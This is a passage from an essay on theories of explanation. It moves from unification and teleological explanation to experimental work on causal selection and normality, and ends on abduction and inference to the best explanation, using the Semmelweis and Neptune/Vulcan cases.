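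Kitcher thought this solved the flagpole problem without appealing to causes. We already derive the sizes of poles, houses and mountains from how they came to be. Deriving sizes from shadows would add a second pattern that yields hardly any new conclusions, and it wouldn't work for objects in the dark. Kitcher also reversed premise 1, holding that our beliefs about causes come from our explanatory patterns. But economy probably doesn't always give the right direction of explanation. With Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate Mars's past positions from its present one just as economically as its future positions, yet its present position doesn't explain its past ones.

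Unification looks more attractive when we want to explain a regularity. In London, more boys than girls were born in each of 82 successive years. Kitcher, quoted by Lange, says that listing the causes of each birth would not help us understand this, because the pattern would still look like "a gigantic coincidence". R. A. Fisher's explanation from natural selection does better. When one sex is scarce, parents who tend to produce it have more grandchildren, which pushes the population towards a stable ratio. Elliott Sober calls such explanations non-causal, because almost any sequence of individual births would lead to the same ratio. But the ratio depends on the resources parents need to raise a child of each sex, and on Woodward's account that makes those resources a cause. So Fisher's explanation is better than the list because it is broader, but the information it gives us is still causal.

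Samuel Baron develops Kitcher's idea in a different way, suggesting that the same explanations might unify physical and mathematical phenomena. If so, mathematics would explain things in its own right. That would help account for the strawberry example, but a theory of this kind would still need a way to rule out the backward deductions.

### Purposes

"Telephones exist for communication" and "we have hearts because they pump blood" are *teleological* explanations, which explain a thing by its *function*, or useful effect. They look odd from a causal point of view because the effect comes after the thing it is supposed to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim answered that, for deliberate actions, a goal is shorthand for an earlier intention. Larry Wright argued more generally in 1976 that a function explains a feature if and only if the function is a consequence of the feature, and the feature is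 there because it has that consequence. Eyes meet this condition without anyone intending anything, since earlier animals with eyes saw better and left more offspring.

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, tested whether ordinary judgements fit Wright's account. In their first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three short stories and marked which of several answers to a why-question they accepted. One story was about Sally, whose park has caves that visitors like for their echoes. It came in three versions:

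- Sally enlarges the caves to make the echoes louder.
- Sally doesn't know about the echoes, but she notices that visitors prefer large caves, so she enlarges them all.
- Sally enlarges the caves by accident while making them safer.

The question was why the caves are large, and the teleological answer was that larger caves produce audible echoes. Across all the stories, participants accepted the teleological answer in 86% of cases when the function was intended, in 50% when it worked without anyone knowing about it, and in 17% when the change was an accident. Acceptance did not differ significantly between artefacts, body parts and things like caves or rocks.

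The low figure for accidents fits Wright's account, because in that version the echoes played no part in making the caves large. The 50% is more puzzling, since the echoes did play a part in the second version. Participants' failure to notice this doesn't seem to fully explain the figure, because in a second experiment with stories of this type, participants agreed 81% of the time that the change would probably not have happened without the function, but accepted the teleological answer only 53% of the time.

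Participants also accepted functions as explanations when there was no designer. When a story about natural selection said that lemurs had evolved large eyes by catching more bugs, or that a fish had become dark blue because this camouflaged it, 94% accepted the function as an explanation. Their answers did depend on whether the process seemed to follow a general pattern. In a story about a breeder who didn't know why his customers liked certain gophers, 58% of those who read only that story accepted the function, compared with 81% of those who had first read two similar stories about him. Repeating the stories about accidents had no such effect. Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people accept a function as an explanation when it helped to bring the feature about through a process of a predictable kind.

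Children explain more things by purpose than adults do. Deborah Kelemen (1999) asked children and adults whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy kept animals from sitting on it. Children tended to choose the second answer, while adults reserved such answers for artefacts and parts of living things. In a second study, Kelemen first told the children how physical processes form such objects, but only the fourth graders became less inclined to choose purposes. Frank Keil had earlier found children to be more selective. They explained a plant's green colour by its benefits and an emerald's by its tiny parts. Kelemen objected that Keil's wording, which described being green as "better for" the plant, only makes sense for living things.

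This need not mean that children have a different idea of explanation. In later work by Kelemen and Cara DiYanni, children often thought that someone had made the things they explained by a purpose. If a child believes that somebody made rocks pointy to protect them, the purpose is part of a causal explanation, although a false one.

That defence is harder to apply to educated adults. In *The human function compunction* (Kelemen and Rosset, 2009), undergraduates judged explanations at different speeds. Those who had to answer quickly accepted more false statements about purpose, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life", but did not accept more false physical explanations. A Newswise press release, *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*, reports a similar tendency among physical scientists under time pressure.

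These scientists more likely used a shortcut than believed that the sun shines for our benefit. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* reports five studies with 843 participants, which suggest that people judge such explanations by how well a feature's form suits its function, as a long tail suits balancing. A good fit made people more likely to accept unwarranted explanations even when they had plenty of time. So an explanation can seem good without the right causal history, though it may not actually be good.

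Thinking about functions also affects what people count as a cause. Suppose someone trips a goalkeeper who would have saved a shot. The goal depended on the trip, but no physical process ran from the trip to the ball, so the trip is a cause on Lewis's account but not on Salmon's. In 2010 Lombrozo published experiments that separated dependence from physical connection. When participants thought about events in terms of goals or functions, they judged causes mostly by dependence. When they thought about mechanisms, both dependence and physical connection mattered. People who agree that an explanation should give causes may therefore mean different things by "cause".

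### Reasons

Suppose Nora sold her car, and that she wanted both to save money and to annoy her brother, who had hoped to borrow it. Both are reasons for selling the car, but she may have sold it only for the money. If so, what makes it true that she acted on that reason and not the other?

Donald Davidson used this kind of question in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) to argue that reasons are causes. Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by showing why it made sense to the person, not by causing it. But Nora's desire to annoy her brother would have made just as much sense of the sale. Davidson's answer is that her desire for money caused her to sell, and the other desire didn't.

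Davidson's opponents argued that a reason is too closely tied in meaning to the action to be its cause, since wanting to sell a car partly consists of being disposed to sell it. Davidson replied that such ties hold between descriptions. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause. His opponents also objected that no strict laws link desires to actions. Davidson pointed out that we can know a stone broke a window without knowing a strict law about stones and windows.

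Davidson later raised a difficulty for his own account. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and realises that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go *for* that reason. A reason must therefore cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify that way. This is a problem for theories of action more than for premise 1, which requires only that reasons are causes.

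The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain behaviour differently depending on whether they regard it as intended. They mostly explain intended behaviour with reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the person based the decision to act, as in "she got off the train early because she wanted to walk". They explain unintended behaviour with what Malle calls causes, as in "she missed her stop because she was tired". People sometimes explain an intended act by the background to the person's reasons instead, such as their upbringing.

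Malle's "cause" is narrower than Lewis's, because it covers only what produces behaviour without the person choosing it. His finding is therefore compatible with Davidson's view, but it shows that causal information in the wrong form can fail to answer the question being asked. An account of the nerve signals in Nora's hand as she signed the papers would describe causes of the sale, but not why she sold the car.

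### Kinds

People seem to regard some properties as belonging to a thing because of the kind of thing it is, and others as merely common among things of that kind. In experiments by Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham, which Lombrozo summarises, people found it natural to say that something is crunchy because it is a carrot, but not that something has a radio because it is a car. Frequency can't explain the difference, because people judged crunchiness to be about as common among carrots as radios are among cars.

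A causal theorist can say that the name of the kind stands in for a cause the speaker may not know in detail. Manufacturers make tyres round because tyres have to roll, and whatever makes a plant grow into a carrot also makes it crunchy. By Lewis's tolerant standard, "because it is a tyre" gives some information about the causal history, for instance that the thing isn't round by accident. But Lombrozo points out that the same pattern appears for all sorts of objects, which suggests that it doesn't rest on beliefs about any particular mechanism. Prasada and Dillingham think the relation isn't causal, and that people see being round as one aspect of being a tyre.

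The experiments that Lombrozo describes don't settle this. If the causal theorist is right, such explanations are usually shallow, because they identify the sort of cause but give little detail about it. If Prasada and Dillingham are right, people accept some explanations that premise 1 leaves out, but these explain why a thing has a lasting property, while premise 1 is only about events.

### A weaker premise

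The mother's failure to share her strawberries is an event, however, and so is each failed walk around Königsberg. These cases are enough to show that premise 1 is too strong as it stands. A version that allows for them is:

To explain an event is to give information about what it depended on, which for most events means information about its causes.

Purposes and reasons don't require this change, since a purpose that really explains a feature helped to bring it about, and Davidson gives a good argument that reasons are causes. The mathematical cases do require it, but the change is small. Someone could alter the number of strawberries or the layout of the bridges, with predictable results. Only the link between these facts and the outcome is mathematical.

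It would be a mistake to weaken the premise further and count any deduction from a broad pattern as an explanation, because the length of a flagpole's shadow would then count again as explaining the flagpole's height.

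## Why this cause and not another

Nora mentions only the cancelled train, though by premise 1's standard, thousands of other causes would also explain why she was late. Picking one cause out of many as worth mentioning is called *causal selection*. Lewis wrote in 1973, about how people do this, that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward replies in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that experiments since then have found systematic patterns in the causes people select.

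### Foils

According to legend, someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "Because that's where the money is." Lombrozo points out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. The *foil* is the alternative in a question of the form "why this rather than that?" According to *Explanation and determination* (2011), philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve such a contrast. People often leave the foil unspoken.

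In 1980, van Fraassen defined a why-question as having three parts: the explanandum, a *contrast class* made up of the explanandum and its alternatives, and a relation that determines which facts are relevant. A good answer favours the explanandum over the rest of the class. Suppose Priya, who works in Nora's office, was also due at the restaurant and came on time. "Why was Nora late?" may then have the contrast class {Nora is late, Nora is on time} or {Nora is late, Priya is late}. The cancelled train is a good answer to the first question, but it answers the second only if Priya didn't need the train. Van Fraassen left the relevance relation to context. Kitcher and Salmon objected that, without some limit on this relation, any truth could count as explaining any other.

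In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposes what is usually called the *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history in which Q didn't happen. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis, and Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones became ill, as long as Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it doesn't explain the contrast, though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, in which a researcher looks for causes by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't.

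Lipton's condition excludes some answers that Lewis would allow. Lewis asks for a cause of P that would not have caused Q if Q had happened. He said he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash.

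The difference condition also helps with an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A farmer cites the drought to explain a famine in India, while an official at the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton suggests they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stores may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

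Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but with only one thermometer, there is no second history from which a corresponding event could be missing. The word "corresponding" is also hard to define. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Two real cases also usually differ in several ways, some of which may have made the foil more likely.

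The thermometer problem seems the easiest to solve. Lipton thinks that Jones is a substitute for someone we can't observe, Smith as he would have been without paresis. In a structural causal model we don't need the substitute, because we can lower the temperature, leave everything else alone, and work out that the mercury falls. But the problem of several differences remains. The foil "on time" gives us no reason to cite the cancelled train rather than the lack of a taxi, yet it would be odd for Nora to say that she was late because there was no taxi.

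### Normal and abnormal causes

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that people call something a cause when it departs from the normal course of events, and treat whatever is normally there as a mere condition. On their account, this is why people blame a forest fire on lightning and not on oxygen. What counts as normal depends on who is asking. A farmer used to low food stores may blame a famine on drought, while an official who expects regular droughts may blame the government for not preparing.

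In 1986, Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this idea into a psychological theory, the *abnormal conditions focus model*, in which people consider the factors without which the event would not have happened and pick the one that is abnormal compared with a background case. The statistical questions in Kelley's theory take on a new role here, because their answers show whether Kim or last night was the unusual factor. The normal case thus serves as the default foil. On a normal evening the train runs and there is still no free taxi at Nora's station, so only the cancellation makes tonight different.

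Things can be abnormal because they are rare or because they break a rule. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the effect of rules in 2008 with a story about a philosophy department. The receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

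*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews several follow-ups. When the rules let professors take pens too, participants were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In another version, the professors always took pens although they weren't allowed to, while the assistants were allowed to but never did. Participants still tended to pick the professor as the cause, so the effect doesn't come only from rarity. In a further study, people with opposing moral views about abortion and euthanasia made opposing causal judgements about those who carried them out.

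How much something seems like a cause also depends on how normal the other causes are. In an experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number, which is 2 in one version and 11 in another. In both versions, the coin lands heads and Alex rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say Alex won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11, though heads was equally likely in both. This difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice was enough to win.

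### Weighing necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues propose a formula that covers these findings. They suggest that, to judge whether C caused E, people imagine various ways the situation could have gone, and imagine normal possibilities more often than abnormal ones. When they imagine C absent, they check whether C was *necessary*, meaning that E would not have happened without it, given the other causes that were actually present. When they imagine C present, they check whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that E would still happen if the other causes varied as they normally do. The strength of C as a cause of E is then

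strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

The probabilities here measure how normal each possibility is, so a forbidden act can have a low probability even if people do it every day.

In the model of Nora's evening, let A be the cancellation, with a probability of 0.1, and B the lack of a taxi, with a probability of 0.9. Tonight both were present and each was necessary. The cancellation is sufficient whenever there is no taxi (0.9), and the lack of a taxi is sufficient whenever there is a cancellation (0.1). So

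A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Now suppose that either of two causes is enough to make Nora late: a cancellation (A, 0.1) or a meeting that runs over (B, 0.9). Tonight both happened. Neither was necessary, because the other would have made her late anyway, but each was sufficient:

A: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

B: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The rare cause now counts for less. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this prediction, and they tested it in two experiments with 480 people each, of whom 426 and 370 passed the comprehension checks. In one story, Suzy and Billy walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. The detector needs two people in some versions and one in others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy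 caused the detector to go off. The second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules. The mean ratings were:

| | Cause normal | Cause abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both causes needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules, either cause enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Chance events, both causes needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Chance events, either cause enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The effect of abnormality reverses in both experiments, as the formula predicts. This is a problem for psychologists such as Mark Alicke, who think that people call rule-breakers causes because they want to blame them. Breaking a rule made Billy seem less of a cause when Suzy alone would have set off the detector, but if people were only looking to blame him, it should have made him seem more of one.

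The sizes of the effects fit less well. When both causes are needed, the formula simplifies to

strength = 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(other cause)).

When either cause is enough, the strength is P(C). A given change in P(C) should therefore make at least as much difference when either cause is enough as when both are needed. But breaking a rule changed the ratings by 2.24 points when both causes were needed and by only 0.93 when either was enough. Icard and colleagues set out to predict only the directions of the changes, and ratings needn't rise evenly with the scores. Still, blame may have added to the effect when both causes were needed. The effect was smaller in the one story with a good outcome, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good outcome. With chance events, the two changes were closer, at 1.00 and 0.78.

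The simplified formula also implies that, when both causes are needed, breaking a rule should raise someone's rating more if the other person breaks one too. A later experiment with 1,008 participants confirmed this.

### Other models

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, agree that people imagine alternatives, but think they use them differently. In their model, the alternatives stay fairly close to what actually happened. For each factor, people keep its actual value with probability s, and otherwise pick a value according to how probable it is. They then judge C to be a cause of E to the extent that C and E are correlated across these alternatives. A value of 0.73 for s fitted the experiments best. For Nora's evening, this raises the imagined probability of a cancellation from 0.1 to

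0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757,

and that of having no taxi from 0.9 to 0.973. Her lateness then has a correlation of 0.95 with the cancellation and 0.28 with the lack of a taxi. In the version where a cancellation or a long meeting would each be enough, the correlations are 0.14 for the cancellation and 0.49 for the meeting. Both models thus rank the causes in the same order, and Quillien and Lucas find that both fit most earlier data well.

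Icard's formula and Quillien and Lucas's model differ in one simple case, where either of two causes is enough to produce the effect. On Icard's formula, the strength of a cause then depends only on its own probability. Quillien and Lucas's model implies that a cause is also stronger when the other cause is improbable. People rated causes this way in experiments by Adam Morris and colleagues, though the experiment with the coin and dice had found no such effect.

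Quillien and Lucas also designed games for which the models make different predictions. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two of the urns have one coloured ball out of ten, and two have nine out of ten. The player draws four coloured balls. Three would have been enough, so no single draw was necessary, and Icard's formula therefore predicts higher causal ratings for the probable draws. But the 37 participants gave higher ratings to the improbable draws, by 6.45 to 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

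In another game, a player draws one ball from each of three urns, which have 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls out of 20, and wins with at least two coloured balls. When all three drawn balls were coloured, 275 participants rated the draw from the middle urn highest, at 6.57, followed by the draws from the urn with one coloured ball (5.67) and the urn with nineteen (5.20). The model's correlations are in the same order, at 0.46, 0.33 and 0.19. In a second version, the player drew a black ball from the urn with nineteen coloured ones but still won. A different group of 267 participants rated the draw from the urn with one coloured ball above the draw from the middle urn, by 7.44 to 6.42. Quillien and Lucas attribute this reversal to people imagining alternatives close to what actually happened.

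Woodward thinks there is a simpler explanation: people might find the most probable combination of draws that is enough to win, and then pick the least probable draw in it. When all three balls are coloured, the most probable winning pair comes from the urns with 10 and 19 coloured balls, and the draw from the urn with 10 is less probable. When the third ball is black, the only winning pair comes from the other two urns, and the draw from the urn with one coloured ball is less probable. This procedure also gives the right answer for the four urns, where the most probable winning trios have one improbable draw and two probable ones. However, it only picks out one draw, while the correlations give every draw a score. Ratings of the other draws could therefore help decide between the two accounts, but in the three-urn game the difference between the two lower-rated urns was not statistically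 significant.

Tobias Gerstenberg's *counterfactual simulation model* describes how people judge causes in physical events they watch, such as one ball hitting another and sending it through a gate. In this model, people use their sense of how objects move to simulate what would have happened without the first ball. The more confident they are that the second ball would have missed the gate, the more they see the first ball as the cause. Eye movements support this, because people judging such collisions also look where the balls would have gone had they not collided. The model fitted participants' judgements better than a rival that used only features of what actually happened, and a second experiment extended the test to scenes with several candidate causes.

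Gerstenberg and Icard studied normality with moving balls in 2020. As Woodward describes the experiment, two balls roll towards a third, and each meets a blocker. One blocker usually lets its ball through, and the other usually stops it. When both balls were needed to send the third through a gate, and both got through, participants overwhelmingly chose the ball that is usually stopped. When either was enough, they chose the ball that usually gets through. Nobody was to blame in this experiment, so blame can't be the only reason for the reversal. But the formula failed when both balls were needed and both were stopped. Each blocker alone was then enough to keep the third ball out, so by the formula participants should have chosen the blocker that more often stops its ball. They chose each about half the time.

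*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes a test in a more realistic situation, with immediate and more distant causes that make their effects probable but not certain. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading models and also specifies the mental steps behind people's judgements. None of the models was fully successful.

### Causation, explanation or conversation

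One view is that selection is part of causation itself. Morris and colleagues treat whether something was a cause and how much of a cause it was as a single judgement. In their example of a forest fire, the colour of a camper's shirt scores zero, the oxygen scores low and the match scores high. The philosophers Bebb and Beebee discuss a related worry, using the example of Jack, a gardener who doesn't water some plants, which then die. The plants would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered them, but people say that only Jack caused their death. If people are right, what causes what seems to depend partly on whose job it was to act.

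Woodward replies that selection is only one kind of causal judgement. People select from factors they already regard as causally relevant, and some of their other causal judgements don't depend on normality. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her rock broke the bottle, however often each throws rocks and whether or not they had permission. In experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues with simulated collisions of this kind, participants gave the first object the highest possible rating and the second object zero, regardless of how common each object was. If Woodward is right, premise 1 can stand as a claim about what explanations contain, but we need a separate account of which causes people mention.

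Hilton looked for that account in the rules of conversation. He argued in 1990 that people explain things *to someone*, so their explanations should follow those rules. A speaker should say what is true and relevant, and shouldn't tell listeners what they already know. If Sam knows that the station rarely has free taxis, Nora doesn't need to mention it.

This works well for foils, which depend on what the questioner wants to know, but less well for normality, since Sam would presumably have settled on the train while sitting alone at the table. Icard and colleagues also argue that conversational rules would either favour the abnormal cause in every case or make no difference, so these rules don't predict the reversal. The pattern can still be useful in conversation. Someone who knows that Nora needed either a train or a taxi, and hears her blame the lack of a taxi, can infer that there usually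 is one.

### When a selection is mistaken

Several philosophers and psychologists think people select the cause that would be best to intervene on. Take A and B again, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If both are needed and we want to produce the effect, ensuring A gives a 90% chance of success, while ensuring B gives only 10%. If either is enough and we want to prevent the effect, removing A leaves a 90% chance of the effect, while removing B leaves 10%. So the rare cause is the better target in the first case and the common one in the second, which matches people's ratings. With the opposite goal, the two targets are equally good in each case, so the cause people select is never the worse choice.

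If selection serves a purpose like this, people can do it badly. Woodward's example is a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. The malnutrition would not have killed the patient by itself, but it made many infections deadly. Any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so on Icard's formula the infection is the stronger cause, and a doctor would very likely put it on the death certificate. But treating malnutrition would be a better way to prevent such deaths, because a patient who escapes one infection may well die of another. Woodward knows of no experiments on which cause people would choose here, but he thinks there is a good case for choosing malnutrition, even if most people don't. For a doctor choosing a drug for a patient who is still alive, though, the infection is the more useful cause to know.

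## Abduction and inference to the best explanation

People need some idea of what the causes were before they can choose which one to mention. According to premise 2, they get that idea by comparing how well rival hypotheses explain the evidence. Peirce and Harman each contributed part of this view, though their ideas differ more than the shared name "abduction" suggests.

### A reason to suspect

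In a lecture at Harvard in 1903, Peirce gave abduction this form:

We observe a surprising fact, C.

If A were true, C would be a matter of course.

So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, applies this to a burning object that goes out when put in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier held that a burning object combines with oxygen. If so, it is a matter of course that the object goes out, because a vacuum contains no oxygen. On an older theory, a burning object releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air. A vacuum contains no air to take up the phlogiston, so on this theory too it is a matter of course that the object goes out. The two theories contradict each other, yet by Peirce's schema we have reason to suspect that each is true.

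The schema would therefore be a bad rule for deciding what to believe, but Peirce probably didn't intend it as one. He wrote that abduction "merely suggests that something may be". Most commentators think he was describing how people form hypotheses. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, also reports another reading, on which Peirce was asking which hypotheses are worth pursuing, which depends partly on practical matters such as the cost of a test. The schema seems to fit this reading better because, as Peirce noticed, A already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before using the schema.

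It is also hard to say which facts call for an explanation. Being improbable isn't enough. Any particular person is very unlikely to win a lottery, but somebody has to, and the winner's luck needs no explanation. People could reasonably disagree about whether Evelyn Adams's two New Jersey Lottery wins, in 1985 and 1986, needed one. Cabrera suggests that there may be no general test and people learn to recognise such facts through practice.

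### A reason to believe

Harman's 1965 rule has a stronger conclusion. If a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would, we may infer that it is true. Harman thought that "better" would presumably depend on which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less *ad hoc* (contrived to fit the evidence), and which explains more. He declined to say more about how to weigh them.

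The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes this kind of inference from deduction and from induction on frequencies. Sam could use all three at the restaurant:

- Deduction: no trains run when the signal has failed, and the signal has failed, so no trains are running.
- Induction: Nora was late for nine of the last ten dinners, so she will probably be late for this one.
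- Inference to the best explanation: a cancelled train would explain both the empty chair and the alert better than forgetfulness would, so the company has cancelled the train.

If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true. The other two inferences can reach a false conclusion even from true premises, and new information can undo them. If Sam learns that Nora spent the day at a friend's flat next door, the cancelled train stops being a good explanation of the empty chair.

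Frequencies can also be part of what someone wants to explain. A person who has seen many grey elephants, and none of any other colour, may infer that all elephants are grey because this would best explain what they have seen. Harman thought that sound induction always works like this.

Harman's rule also differs from a simpler account, defended by Hempel, on which evidence supports a theory if we can deduce the evidence from the theory and some background assumptions. This condition is too easy to satisfy. We can deduce "nothing burns in a vacuum" from "nothing burns in a vacuum, and the Moon is hollow", but the observation gives us no reason to believe the Moon is hollow. The account is also too strict. Dellsén imagines a theory that gives an earthquake next week a probability of 0.1%, while every rival gives it less than 0.00001%. If the earthquake happens, it supports the theory, even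 though nobody could have deduced it from the theory.

Harman's rule improves on the previous account only if explaining is more than deducing. If we define explanation as Hempel and Oppenheim did, as deduction from laws and particular facts, the two accounts are almost the same. Premise 2 therefore needs something like the causal view of explanation in premise 1.

### Lovely and likely explanations

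Peter Lipton's version of the theory, as Dellsén describes it, has two stages. People first produce a short list of candidate explanations and then choose the best one. What they already believe keeps the list short, which is why Sam never considers the possibility that Nora has joined a circus.

The "best" explanation could mean two things. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, calls an explanation *likely* if it is probably true, and *lovely* if it would, if true, give us a lot of understanding. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely, since it does little more than repeat that opium puts people to sleep. A conspiracy theory that explained every odd event of the past year would be lovely but unlikely.

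If "best" only meant "most probable", the theory would be nearly empty. It would state that scientists accept the hypothesis they consider most probable, without explaining how they decide which one that is. Lipton compares this to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. He therefore proposes that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. To defend this, he has to say what makes an explanation lovely, show that people generally judge lovelier explanations to be likelier, and show that loveliness is the reason they do.

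Defining loveliness has proved difficult. Many philosophers simply list virtues such as simplicity and breadth, as Harman did, and Lipton thought his definition would usually agree with such a list. Dellsén reports a counterexample by Elliott. We can see very distant stars either because the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has always travelled at the same speed, or because the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Elliott thinks both hypotheses would make the starlight equally understandable, though the first is clearly better. Lipton could reply that the second gives less understanding because it leaves us wondering why light slowed down. But he would then need a way to measure understanding, which he never provided.

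### Childbed fever

Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at a maternity hospital in Vienna in the 1840s. Many women there died of childbed fever, and the death rate was much higher in the first of its two wards than in the second. Semmelweis considered several explanations, including "epidemic influences" on the surrounding districts, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. An epidemic influence might have explained why women caught the fever, but not why they caught it in the first ward *rather than* the second, because it would have affected both wards alike. Using the second ward as the foil ruled out many candidate explanations.

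Semmelweis eventually noticed that medical students, often straight from dissecting corpses, examined women in the first ward but not in the second. He inferred that they were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and he made them wash in chloride of lime. Deaths in the first ward then fell below those in the second. Lipton points out that the hypothesis now explained another contrast, between the first ward before and after the washing.

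Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, replies that this is a nearly perfect case of Mill's method of difference and that explanation plays little part in it. Semmelweis looked for the one thing that differed between the wards and then removed it. In his account, he stresses that nothing else changed in the first ward that could have lowered the death rate.

The method of difference shows that washing reduced the deaths, but it may not show why, since chloride of lime removes many things from people's hands. Semmelweis settled on invisible matter from corpses because it would account for both the difference between the wards and the effect of the washing. That looks like a judgement about what explains the evidence. Norton could answer that Semmelweis already knew what the students had been touching, and that this knowledge was enough.

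### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's theory of gravity. The theory had succeeded nearly everywhere else, so rather than reject it, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed that an unknown eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given them.

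Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. The pull of the other planets slowly turns its elliptical orbit around the Sun, but the orbit turns faster than it should on Newton's theory, by about 43 seconds of arc, or a hundredth of a degree, per century. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that the extra motion follows from his general theory of relativity.

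Vulcan would have been about as lovely an explanation as Neptune. Each accounted for a small deviation with one ordinary planet and kept a very successful theory intact. Vulcan even had a precedent in Neptune. The main difference was how easily astronomers could have overlooked the planet. Neptune is faint and far away, but a planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have shown up near the Sun sooner or later. When Simon Newcomb reviewed the problem in 1895, he dismissed Vulcan because he thought such a planet could not have escaped notice for so long. This reason was fairly weak when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, but it became stronger with every search that found nothing.

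The other explanations did no better. One was that the Sun bulged at its equator, but the bulge would have had to be larger than observations allowed. Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance very slightly faster than Newton thought, in proportion to

1 / r^2.0000001574

instead of 1 / r². This gave the right motion for Mercury but the wrong one for the Moon. By the middle of 1915, evidence contradicted every specific proposal.

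Both planets were worth looking for, so Peirce's "reason to suspect" fits both cases. If astronomers had applied Harman's rule before anyone had searched, they would probably have believed that both existed.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen objects to inference to the best explanation on the grounds that we can choose only among the hypotheses somebody has proposed, so our choice may be "the best of a bad lot". If none of those hypotheses is true, even a perfect judge of explanations will pick a false one. In 1860, for example, nobody could have inferred general relativity from Mercury's orbit, because nobody had thought of it. Dellsén gives an example from biology, where Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different false theory of heredity, and biologists proposed the chromosome theory only in the early twentieth century.

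Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses would guarantee that one of them is true. But this hypothesis predicts hardly anything, so it would almost never count as the best explanation.

Lipton argued that the objection undermines itself. Van Fraassen seems to grant that scientists can rank the hypotheses on their list reliably. To do this, they need background theories that are mostly true, and they or their predecessors must have thought of those theories, so they can't be so bad at thinking of true ones. Dellsén answers that people can rank hypotheses sensibly on the basis of false beliefs, just as a logician can reason without error from false premises. For example, geologists had good reason to reject Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift as long as they accepted the mistaken geophysical view that continents couldn't move that fast.

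Other philosophers reply that background knowledge keeps implausible candidates off the list, so a short list can still be a good one. Cabrera adds that if our background beliefs are hopelessly wrong, every method of inference will fail. But less serious errors can also mislead us. Newton's theory was an excellent approximation, yet confidence in it helped keep the right explanation of Mercury's orbit off the list.

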